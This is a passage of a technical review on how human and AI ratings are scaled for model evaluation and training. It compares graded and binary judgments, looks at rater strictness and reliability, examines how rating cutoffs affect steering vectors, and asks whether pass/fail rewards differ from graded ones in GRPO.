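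Both models' rewards are in log-odds, so the differences between them can be converted to confidence levels. The plain model's difference of 3.83 in favor of the wrong answer corresponds to 98 percent confidence, so it was badly overconfident when it was wrong. The difference of 0.50 for the model with learned cutoffs corresponds to 62 percent. But a model that gave every answer nearly the same score would also have small reward differences when it was wrong. To show that learned cutoffs lower a model's confidence in the right places, the researchers would have to report how large its reward differences are when it is right.

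## Are raters consistent enough for fine grades to matter?

Raters are usually consistent enough for a handful of grades to give a team more information than two labels would, but rarely consistent enough for every point on a 100-point scale to matter. They place their cutoffs differently and don't always repeat their own judgments, so the difference between a 3 and a 4 may depend on who did the rating. Two labels don't solve this problem, because raters also disagree about where "good" starts. With grades, a team can at least estimate how strict each rater is and correct for it.

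### A strict rater and a lenient one

Suppose two raters perceive the quality of every answer identically. The lenient one uses the cutoffs from the running example, and the strict one sets every cutoff half a standard deviation higher. They grade the same 100 answers:

| Grade | Lenient rater's segment | Answers | Strict rater's segment | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −1.64 | 5 | below −1.14 | 13 |
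| 2 | −1.64 to −1.04 | 10 | −1.14 to −0.54 | 17 |
| 3 | −1.04 to −0.39 | 20 | −0.54 to 0.11 | 25 |
| 4 | −0.39 to 0.52 | 35 | 0.11 to 1.02 | 30 |
| 5 | above 0.52 | 30 | above 1.02 | 15 |

The two raters give the same grade to only 44 answers and differ by one grade on the other 56. If a 4 or 5 counts as good, they agree on 80 answers but give opposite labels to the other 20, because the lenient rater calls 65 answers good and the strict one only 45. For example, an answer with a latent score of 0 gets a 4 from the lenient rater and a 3 from the strict one. Collapsing the grades turns this disagreement from the smallest possible on five grades into the largest possible on two labels.

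The labels seem more reliable than the grades by Cohen's kappa, but less reliable by weighted kappa. Cohen's kappa counts any difference in grade as full disagreement, and it rises from 0.27 for the grades to 0.62 for the labels. Weighted kappa counts small differences as partial disagreement, and it falls from 0.82 to 0.62, since the two measures are the same when there are only two labels.

The grades also show where the raters disagree. All 20 disputed answers are among the 35 that the lenient rater graded 4. If we had only that rater's good and bad labels, any of the 65 "good" answers might be one that a stricter rater would reject.

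If the lenient rater judged one model and the strict rater judged an equally good one, the models would score 65 and 45 percent. Their average grades, 3.75 and 3.19, would be misleading too. Assigning answers to raters at random prevents this bias on either scale.

Automatic judges also differ in strictness. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), one AI judge scored each of eight models 0.73 to 1.12 points higher on average than another did, but both ranked the models in the same order. With a fixed pass mark, the same model could pass with one judge and fail with the other.

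Comparing two answers cancels out a rater's overall strictness, because the same person judges both. Raters can still differ in how readily they call a pair a tie. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an AI judge and native speakers of three languages each compared about 100 pairs per language. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.63 and 0.66, but when neither side called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93 percent of the time. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a similar older result, in which people agreed on about 63 percent of comparisons when ties counted and 81 percent when they didn't. Part of that rise comes from having two possible verdicts instead of three.

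### Do people repeat their own grades?

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of model responses on a five-point scale for overall similarity, similarity of form and similarity of meaning. They rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Of 24 repeated ratings of each kind, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Different people agreed least about meaning, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between their ratings, compared with 0.69 for form. Because people were most consistent with themselves on meaning, where they agreed least with each other, the results suggest stable differences between raters more than random noise, though the sample is small.

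The evidence on 100-point scales is less reassuring. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found a rater in PRISM, a public preference dataset, who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This case is not typical, because the researchers were looking for large conflicts. They also compared each rater's scores for differently worded prompts with the same meaning in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The scores differed by 15 points or less in 71 percent of the 281 comparisons and by more than 30 in 17 percent. If the scale were divided into five grades of 20 points each, scores within 15 points of each other would always fall in the same grade or neighboring ones.

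The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the difference in scores may arise because a rater who scores nearly everything above 90 can't be very inconsistent. Still, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove the difference. The reversals also show how a moderate shift in scores can change the label of every prompt near a cutoff.

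### Reliability and the number of grades

Psychologists have studied this question for a century, mostly with questionnaires. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people rate a store or restaurant on scales of different lengths. One to three weeks later, 129 of them did it again:

| Levels on the scale | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
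|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The two-level scale was significantly less reliable than scales with six to ten levels, but its difference from the five-level scale could be due to chance.

Other studies also find that the gains slow around six to eight levels. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, tested 3,434 students on their career interests and put the turning point at 7.6 levels. For the least reliable of six interests, reliability was 0.63 with five levels, 0.73 with seven and 0.84 with a continuous slider. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), a study of 1,358 students, found lower precision with two to five options and no improvement beyond six. Merging grades afterward can do little harm if enough remain. In *Comparison of two rating scales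 with the orofacial esthetic scale*, merging 11 levels into 5 hardly lowered reliability.

The evidence is mixed. Preston and Colman cite a 1971 study in which Matell and Jacoby concluded that two levels may be adequate and that collapsing longer scales would not harm reliability or validity. In the 2019 study, the scales' ability to predict outside criteria did not follow the same pattern as their precision. Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?*, also found that the number of options had no systematic effect on validity in samples of 893 and 1,213 people. However, scores clustered at the ends of the scale more often with two or three options.

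Two levels can do well partly because questionnaires add up many answers, which restores some of the gradation. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, going from three levels to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 on a test with 11 questions, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 on one with 61. A model's answer often gets a single overall rating, so the number of grades should matter more than it does in a questionnaire.

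Raters can also be repeatable without being accurate. A rater who gives every answer a 4 is perfectly repeatable, but those ratings don't help the team tell better answers from worse ones. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that rating style causes up to a quarter of the variation in questionnaire scores, which can make longer scales seem more reliable than they are. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* corrected for these styles and still found reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.82 with 11 levels, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 with four. At least in that study, style did not fully explain the longer scale's advantage.

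No single number of levels suits every task. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarizes an influential review in which Cox described the choice as a trade-off between the detail a scale can record and the detail people can report reliably. He considered two or three levels too few and saw no benefit in more than nine.

### Binary, graded and pairwise judgments of text

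The most striking evidence for two labels comes from *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data. Annotators judged texts on four-level scales, and the researchers then merged the lower two levels and the upper two:

| Judgment | Kappa, four levels | Kappa, two labels | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Written by a native speaker | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
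| Written by a human | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Appropriate | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Reinforces a stereotype | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

Kappa at least doubled for the first three judgments. But it also rose from 0.27 to 0.62 for the strict and lenient raters above, even though they rank every answer identically. The rank correlations suggest a similar explanation here, since annotators ordered the texts fairly similarly but used the levels differently. Where annotators agreed little to begin with, as on stereotypes, merging the levels didn't create agreement.

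In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, three people graded 300 items. Each pair of raters gave the same grade on 46 to 53 percent of the items and grades within one step on 78 to 82 percent. Each pair therefore differed by two steps or more on about a fifth of the items, which a small difference in strictness can't explain.

Well-defined yes-or-no questions can produce much higher agreement. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people checked models' answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against specific criteria. They agreed on 94.5 percent of 200 judgments, with a kappa of 0.82. The study had no graded version for comparison, so the agreement may be due as much to the precise criteria as to the use of two labels.

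Few studies compare formats directly, and their results are mixed. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three annotators agreed on an average of 74.6 percent of yes-or-no judgments but only 57.6 percent of pairwise choices. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 for the yes-or-no judgments and from −0.02 to 0.23 for the pairwise choices. However, the questions differed between the two formats, and the annotators may have had very few conversations in common, perhaps seven, since agreement on two other questions was always a multiple of one-seventh. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), by contrast, five experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when scoring them one at a time.

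*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports average agreement of 0.67 among five annotators making binary choices and 0.72 among five others using a five-point scale. When the annotators repeated some judgments a week later, self-agreement was 0.73 in the binary group and 0.76 in the five-point group. The paper doesn't name the agreement measure, and with five people per group, the difference could easily come from who was in each.

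*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a stronger design, in which 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items on each of three scales. Agreement between people and AI judges was highest on the 0-to-5 scale. But raters could give fractional scores, so the scales differed more in range and labels than in how fine a distinction they allowed.

### Learning who is harsh

If raters use a scale differently, a team can try to learn their habits. Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 people the same 1,020 questions on an 11-point scale and used the answers from 20 of them to predict how the other 19 would answer. They also made a five-point version by merging neighboring scores, and a binary version by keeping only whether a score was positive or negative and randomly assigning neutral scores to one or the other.

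The simpler of their two methods, regularized averaging, counts how many people gave each score and pulls the result toward the typical distribution across all questions. To predict the share of people who would give a 3 or less, it uses only whether each known rater gave a 3 or less, so a 1 and a 3 count the same. The other method, a neural network, receives each person's score separately, so it can learn that a mildly negative score from a usually harsh rater often goes with positive scores from others.

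On the five-point scale, the network needed about 44 percent fewer people to match regularized averaging, or about 10 instead of 18. On an 11-point scale it needed 54 percent fewer, and with binary answers it needed about 17 people instead of 18. When the aim was to predict only which side people would choose, the reduction was smaller, at 29 percent with five points and 36 percent with 11.

These figures compare two ways of combining answers on the same scale, so they don't show that switching from binary to five-point questions reduces the number of raters by 44 percent. The network also needs extra answers for training, so the overall saving is smaller. In the researchers' example with 10,000 questions, a 29 percent saving per question reduces the total from 200,000 scores to 160,000, or by 20 percent.

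The main limitation is that the questions asked about social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives, rather than model outputs. An attitude score describes the person who gives it, so the network may have learned which people hold similar views as well as who rates harshly. Everyone also answered every question, whereas most preference datasets have only a few judgments per item from a changing set of raters.

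Kagrecha and colleagues also illustrate what a simple approval rate can hide. Suppose 60 percent of people approve of an abortion policy and 60 percent approve of a traffic policy. With invented percentages, the grades might be:

| Policy | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Approve | Strongly approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 35% | 5% | 5% | 55% |
| Traffic | 5% | 35% | 55% | 5% |

Similarly, two model answers could get the same share of thumbs-up even if users are sharply divided over one and most have only mild opinions about the other, and collecting more thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would not reveal the difference.

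### The case for asking a yes-or-no question

A team can also ask for binary judgments from the start and get finer information by varying the question. In *Two is better than one*, Shan, Sun and Wang (2026) analyze this approach for online platforms, where ratings often cluster at the top of the scale. They chose binary questions because they are simple and people struggle to express small differences accurately with numbers.

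In their model, each item has a quality between 0 and 1, equal to its rank among all items. Each of k users answers yes or no, and a better item is never less likely to get a yes. The platform ranks items by their number of yes answers. The platform's score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, with ties counting as zero.

Suppose ten users each judge, without error, whether an item is in the top half. Their answers are identical, so they sort the items into two groups, and the score is 0.50. If the users instead have different cutoffs, evenly spaced from 1/11 to 10/11, their answers sort the items into 11 groups and the score rises to 0.91. Asking everyone the same question can also score above 0.50 if the question is vague enough for the share of yes answers to rise gradually with quality. The best such question the researchers found scored about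 0.79, and they proved that none can exceed 0.853.

Choosing each question based on the previous answers works even better. The first user judges whether the item's quality is above 0.5. The next cutoff is 0.75 after a yes or 0.25 after a no, and each later cutoff is the midpoint of the range that remains. Ten answers can then separate 1,024 groups, for a score of 0.999, but only if the platform ranks items by the full sequence of answers rather than the number of yeses.

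The paper doesn't compare binary questions with graded ones, so its results don't show that binary questions are better. In the same idealized model, one user who sorts items into five evenly spaced grades scores 0.80, the same as four users who each answer one yes-or-no question. The binary design is therefore attractive if answering yes or no takes much less effort than giving a grade, or if people can't apply several cutoffs reliably. The results don't justify splitting existing grades at one point, because that gives every rater the same cutoff.

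The high scores also depend on users knowing exactly which side of a cutoff an item is on. Even without that assumption, splitting an ordinary, noisy question into a lenient and a strict version, each shown to half the users, improves the ranking. If 40 percent of users say yes to an item, the ideal lenient version would get a yes from 80 percent and the strict one from none, which leaves the average unchanged but reduces the variance by two-thirds. Shan and colleagues don't calculate how quickly the larger gains shrink with noise. They allow users to differ in strictness, but only by averaging over users, which requires matching users to items at random.

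Writing questions with the right cutoffs takes some testing. Shan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Garg and Johari, in which 200 workers judged whether writing samples were "Fair" or better, "Good" or better, and so on. The wording shifted the cutoff as intended for most samples, but none of the questions could separate the worst ones.

### A separate set of cutoffs for each rater

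A team that collects grades can correct for strictness with a hierarchical ordinal model. This is ordinal regression with an extra term for each rater:

Probability that rater j gives answer i a grade of k or lower = σ(cₖ + sⱼ − qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the answer's latent score, cₖ is the average rater's cutoff above grade k, and sⱼ is the rater's strictness. A positive sⱼ raises all of that rater's cutoffs by the same amount. A fuller version estimates each rater's cutoffs separately, which also accounts for raters who avoid 1s and 5s.

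The model is hierarchical because it treats the raters as a sample from a population and estimates how much strictness varies in that population. This keeps a few ratings from producing an extreme estimate of someone's strictness. Suppose strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters, and a single rating measures it with a standard error of 1. If a rater seems 0.8 stricter than average after four ratings, the model estimates the difference as 0.4. If the rater still seems 0.8 stricter after 100 ratings, the estimate is 0.77.

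Once the team knows the cutoffs, differences in strictness can help. A 4 from the lenient rater and a 3 from the strict one place an answer between −0.39 and 0.11, a narrower range than either grade gives alone. The two raters' eight cutoffs divide the latent score into nine segments, compared with three for their good and bad labels.

Estimating a rater's strictness requires that raters judge some of the same answers, or that answers be assigned to raters at random. If a strict rater saw only one model's answers, the data would not show whether the low grades came from the rater's strictness or from poor answers. Discarding judgments that disagree, as HelpSteer2-Preference did, also removes evidence about how raters differ.

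A single strictness value per rater may be too simple. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applied a related model to ratings of online comments and found that raters' strictness varied with the question and the comment's target. Agreement among people also varied with the question. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for whether a comment was respectful and 0.54 for a question about status.

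*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* makes the deeper objection that models like this treat every inconsistency as the same kind of noise. It argues that a team should handle a rater with no opinion about a greeting differently from one who is torn about a political answer. Estimating how erratic each rater is would address part of this, because the model could then give less weight to someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. It would not help with a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when others take it to mean "informative", because that rater would pass every consistency test. The team would have to rewrite the question.

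## What happens to steering vectors when attribute ratings are split?

Splitting attribute ratings at a cutoff doesn't always change the direction of a steering vector. If the average activations at each grade lie along a straight line, every cutoff gives the same direction, and the split only makes the estimate noisier. If they lie along a bent path, the direction depends on the cutoff. No published experiment seems to have built steering vectors from the same human-rated texts with and without a split, so nobody knows how much this matters in practice.

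### Three ways to find a direction

Suppose people have rated texts for politeness from 1 to 5, and a developer has recorded a model's activations for each text. There are three common ways to turn these into a steering vector:

Difference of means = average activations above a cutoff − average activations below it

Classifier direction = the weights that best predict which side of the cutoff a text is on

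Regression direction = a vector calculated from every text's activations and its full rating

The simplest regression direction is the covariance between the rating and each coordinate of the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the ratings have only two values, this covariance reduces to the difference of means. The usual steering vector is this difference, so it is the covariance direction computed from split ratings.

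Other researchers fit weights that predict the rating from the activations. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) did this for medical images because many diagnostic concepts, such as variation in the size of cell nuclei, are hard to describe as present or absent. Frising and Balcells did the same for personality scores in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025).

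The difference of means and the classifier often produce similar steering vectors. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest groups overlapped more. A similarity of 0.80 means an angle of 37 degrees, so the choice of method can change the vector even when the labels are identical.

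In Im and Li's *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), the difference of means steered better than a classifier direction. Across seven behaviors, such as refusal and wealth seeking, a Llama chat model steered with the difference of means gave the target answer to multiple-choice questions 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for the classifier direction. Some of that gap may come from steering strength, because the classifier vector was much too short in the paper's illustration and the researchers tried multipliers only up to 3.

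Im and Li also prove that the difference of means is the best single shift for moving negative activations onto their positive counterparts, measured by squared distance. This follows because an average minimizes squared error. The result doesn't guarantee the best change in behavior.

### When the cutoff makes no difference

Let s be the rating. Suppose the average activations at each rating are m + s × u, where m and u are fixed vectors. Then:

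Difference of means = u × (average rating above the cutoff − average rating below it)

Covariance direction = u × variance of the ratings

Both calculations give multiples of u, whatever the cutoff. This holds even when the grades are unequally spaced, which can mislead a comparison of average grades. If the activations move a little between grades 1 and 2 and a lot between 4 and 5, but always along u, both results still point along u.

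The cutoff does change the vector's length. With the shares in the running example (5, 10, 20, 35 and 30 percent, from grade 1 to grade 5), the difference of means is 2.03 times u if "polite" means 4 or 5, and 2.89 times u if it means 2 or more. A developer comparing cutoffs should first scale the vectors to the same length. Otherwise, one cutoff may seem better only because its vector is longer and has a stronger effect.

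A split also makes the direction less precise. The relative efficiency is the squared correlation between the two labels and the full ratings. The last column below assumes that the full ratings would give a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the true direction, and that the errors are spread evenly over many coordinates:

| Ratings counted as polite | Relative efficiency | Cosine with true direction |
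|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 3 or more | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 5 only | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 2 or more | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Splitting the ratings at the usual cutoff loses little information, and 37 percent more texts would make up for the loss. Comparing only the highest-rated and lowest-rated texts can lose even less, as it does when estimating a single slope.

### When the cutoff turns the vector

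Now suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first tracks politeness and rises by 1 with each grade. The second tracks text length. It stays at 0 for grades 1 to 4 and jumps to 2 at grade 5, because the most polite answers add a greeting, an apology and an offer of further help. With the same shares of grades, the vectors are:

| How the vector is built | Politeness | Length | Length per unit of politeness |
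|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more against 1 | 2.89 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 3 or more against the rest | 2.45 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 4 or 5 against the rest | 2.03 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 5 against the rest | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 against 1, others dropped | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Covariance with all ratings | 1.29 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Raising politeness by one grade would add five times as much length with the vector from the highest cutoff as with the vector from the lowest. The two vectors are 36 degrees apart, and more data would not make them converge, because each is correct for its own cutoff.

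Using every rating doesn't remove the length. The covariance direction contains more of it than the vector from the usual cutoff does. But the grades let the developer find the problem by subtracting the average activations at each grade from those at the next. The first three steps are (1, 0) and the last is (1, 2), so something other than politeness changes at the top. The developer could then leave out the 5s or compare 4s and 5s of similar length. With only two labels, there is a single difference and nothing to compare it with. (If raters consider thoroughness part of being polite, the developer may want to keep the length.)

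A simpler check can miss this. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five prompts for each of five levels of a trait and tested with linear regression whether scores along a persona vector (a steering vector for a character trait) rose with the level. This is a good test of whether a vector built from the extremes also orders the levels between them. But the score measures movement only along the vector, so it can rise steadily while the activations also move perpendicular to it, as they do in the length example.

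Steering research gives some reason to expect curved representations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. He concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that steering along a curve helps most where the activations are strongly curved.

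However, a different direction doesn't always steer worse. Braun also built vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompt. They pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. A poorly placed cutoff might therefore leave the effect on politeness intact and mainly cause side effects, such as longer answers, that a test of politeness alone would not detect.

### Why two regressions can disagree

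Even with full ratings, the covariance direction and the weights that best predict the rating can differ. Suppose politeness and length are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the model stores them like this:

First coordinate = politeness + length

Second coordinate = length

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives politeness exactly, so the best weights for predicting it are (1, −1). But politeness has no effect on the second coordinate, so the covariance direction is (1, 0). The weight of −1 helps measure politeness by cancelling the length in the first coordinate. Steering with these weights would also make the text shorter.

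Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the average squared error. In this example, its weights are proportional to (1 + λ, −1). This gives a direction of (2, −1) when λ is 1 and (10, −1) when λ is 9, so increasing λ brings the direction of the weights closer to the covariance direction.

Neuroscientists had already faced this problem when interpreting brain scans. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) points out that a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, but the measurements that best predict the function may come from elsewhere.

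Pahde and colleagues compared the covariance direction with the classifier's in image models, where they could measure the true direction by adding a feature, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recording how the activations changed. In three datasets, the covariance direction was closer to the true one at every layer they tested, although the classifier was better at separating images with and without the added feature. Their labels were binary, but the same reasoning applies to grades.

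The distinction may help explain why good predictions don't always produce good steering. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used regression to predict the scores from the model's activations. The regression directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait. They also shifted the model's choices when it had to pick five of ten statements about itself, but had little influence on open-ended text.

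Before fitting the regression, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score. Ten five-point items allow only 41 different totals, so each regression had at most 41 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many directions would fit those points perfectly, and most of them may not be good for steering. Keeping the grades therefore doesn't determine which direction to use. The covariance direction is the safer default for steering because it reflects how activations change with the rating.

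### Persona vectors and the cutoff at 50

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, usually start from scores that a model assigns. As Lambert notes, the method needs nothing more than a description of the trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed it to build a vector for altruism:

1. Claude wrote 50 moral dilemmas, and the researchers combined each one with five altruistic and five selfish instructions.
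2. Qwen 2.5 7B processed the altruistic and selfish responses, and the researchers averaged its activations over each response.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 0 to 100 for altruism.
4. The researchers kept a pair only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50.
5. They averaged the differences in activations over the remaining pairs.

Here the instruction determines which group a response belongs to, and the score cutoff only removes pairs in which the instruction failed. The remaining pairs all count equally, as in *Persona Matters*.

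*The Assistant Axis* (2026), which built vectors for a range of character traits, used the size of the score gap instead. It started with 240 traits and kept those with at least ten prompt pairs whose scores differed by 50 points or more. This excludes traits that the prompts barely changed, but the scores still don't affect how much each response counts in the average.

A wider gap between the groups may not improve the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship across 50 behaviors between the size of the difference in activations and how well steering worked (R² = 0.002). Braun found that steering was more reliable when the two groups were better separated, but his measure of separation depends on the groups' overlap as well as the distance between their averages. Both studies compared different behaviors, so they don't show whether a stricter cutoff would help for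 any one behavior.

Sun and Zhang's results also show why the middle of the scale matters. Their vector raised the average gift in a game from $15 to $55 out of $100, but steering in the opposite direction had weak and inconsistent effects, and strong negative steering made the model more generous in two games. Responses without any instruction had about the same altruism scores and similar positions along the vector as the selfish ones.

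The researchers suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line, or that the model may be selfish by default. Medium-scoring responses could help distinguish these explanations. If the two traits are opposite ends of one line, the average activations for these responses should lie on the line between the averages for the altruistic and selfish groups.

Finer scores would not correct a judge that measures the wrong thing. When Sun and Zhang steered the model toward forgiveness, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's responses as more forgiving, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In one game, the steered model talked about rebuilding trust while sending the other player less money.

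### Rating a storm from 0 to 12

A rare example with human grades comes from an art installation, based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, in which a language model narrates an endless voyage through a storm. For *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had one artist rate all 529 paragraphs of the novella from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). They wanted the generated text to follow the same rise and fall.

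The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for 74 calm passages, rated 2 or below, and 117 stormy ones, rated 10 or above. It used none of the other 338 passages. A probe, a ridge regression that predicts the rating from the activations, was trained on all 529. On passages left out of its training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the artist's ratings and were off by about two points on the 12-point scale.

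In static steering, the researchers generated one passage using whichever of eight steering settings had come closest to the target in earlier tests. In adaptive steering, they generated a passage with each of the eight settings and kept the one whose probe score was closest to the target. They also tried naming the desired wind force in the prompt, without any steering:

| Method | Rank correlation with target | Average error, as a share of the scale | Passages judged degenerate |
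|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.36 | 25% | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 12% | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 5% | 58% |

"Degenerate" passages strayed from the story, became incoherent or read like a chatbot's writing. An AI judge put half of the passages in this category even without steering or prompting for intensity, so a passage that followed the storm more closely could still be badly written.

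Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 0.96 is circular, because the same probe chose the passages and then measured how well they fit. Picking the closest of eight passages produces good probe scores even where the probe is wrong. To check the result, the artist rated 152 generated passages in shuffled order and without context. His ratings correlated with the target at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting alone.

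The human check confirms that adaptive steering works much better than prompting, but not its advantage over static steering, for which the researchers give no human figure. The check also relies on one person's idea of a storm, and his new ratings of 26 of Conrad's own passages correlated at only 0.74 with his original ratings.

Both methods used the same steering vector from the same 191 passages, so the gain from 0.80 to 0.96 came from generating several candidates and selecting among them. It doesn't show that graded ratings make a better steering vector. The full ratings made it possible to aim for a 6 or an 8 instead of just "calmer" or "stormier", but a probe trained only on the calm and stormy groups might also have ranked the candidates well.

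### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, computed both graded and two-group directions, but from different data. For the graded directions, they gave a model the questionnaire answers of each of 272 Taiwanese students, covering 16 traits such as empathy and loneliness, and used ridge regression to predict the student's trait scores from the model's activations. For the two-group directions, they wrote prompts in which every answer about one trait was at its maximum or minimum and the other answers were random, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

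They added each direction to Llama 8B Instruct and recorded how its answers about all the traits changed. If steering toward loneliness also lowers life satisfaction, for example, the side effect matches a pattern found in people. The steering effects matched the human correlations at r = 0.28 (p = 0.009) for the regression directions and r = 0.14 (p = 0.216) for the two-group directions.

This looks like a win for grades, but the two tests differed in too many ways:

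| | Regression directions | Two-group directions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the scores | Real students | Invented profiles with all-high or all-low answers |
| Traits compared | 16 | 9, chosen for reliability |
| Pairs of traits | 120 | 36 |

With so few pairs, the difference between 0.28 and 0.14 could easily be due to chance. The correlations also measure whether the side effects of steering resemble human patterns, not how well each direction changes its own trait. A second run with the same model gave weaker results.

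In Qwen 14B Instruct, the similarities between the two-group directions matched the human correlations between traits at r = 0.66, so artificial extremes can still capture a good deal of how traits relate to each other.

Wei and colleagues' ratings would allow a proper test. A team could build one vector from the covariance with all 529 ratings and others by splitting them at several cutoffs. It would scale the vectors to the same norm and add each one at the same layer. People who don't know which vector produced each passage would then rate its storminess, coherence and length. The test should include targets in the middle of the scale, where a bend in the path would matter most.

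### Asking for a grade directly

With SteerLM, developers train a model to write answers that match requested grades, rather than building a steering vector. In the procedure that *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, they first train a model to predict human ratings of several attributes, on a scale from 0 to 4, and use it to label a larger set of answers. They then fine-tune a language model on those answers, with the ratings included in the input. Afterward, a user can request a particular combination, such as high helpfulness and low verbosity.

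This handles the example in which length rises only at the top grade more naturally. The model doesn't have to move along one line, so it can learn that going from 4 to 5 in politeness changes things that going from 3 to 4 does not. If length has its own rating, the user can also ask for a polite answer that is short. However, this method requires another round of training, and the model may struggle to produce combinations of ratings that rarely occur in the data.

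Training a model on grades doesn't guarantee that its responses will match the grades requested. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method never explicitly enforces this. The paper's revised version, SteerLM 2.0, has the trained model generate several responses to each prompt, then trains it further to favor those that better match the requested grades.

The method also depends on where the ratings come from. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) built a version that used feedback from GPT-3.5 instead of a model trained on human ratings. The resulting model drifted far from the original, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, became very large. The researchers used their own rules to convert the feedback into attribute values, so the failure may be due more to those rules than to conditioning on grades.

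## Are pass/fail rewards worse than graded ones in training?

A pass/fail reward is usually worse when the underlying score is accurate and quality beyond the cutoff matters. In an experiment on locating objects in images, a model trained with a lenient cutoff gave an excellent answer for 2 percent of images, compared with 39 percent for a model trained on the full score. But reward models often give equally good answers different scores, and training on graded rewards then favors the higher-scoring answers even though they are no better. Merging scores that are too close to tell apart can help, though splitting all scores at the median usually doesn't.

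### What training pays for

Using a cutoff to turn grades into pass/fail labels limits what a team can learn from a dataset, and when those labels serve as rewards, it also changes how the model behaves, because training pushes the model toward whatever earns the reward. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to the same prompt and a reward function scores each one. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. It weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

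Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.20, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95. Leaving out the division, which doesn't affect the comparison between answers, the pushes are:

| Score | Pass mark of 0.5 | Pass mark of 0.75 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

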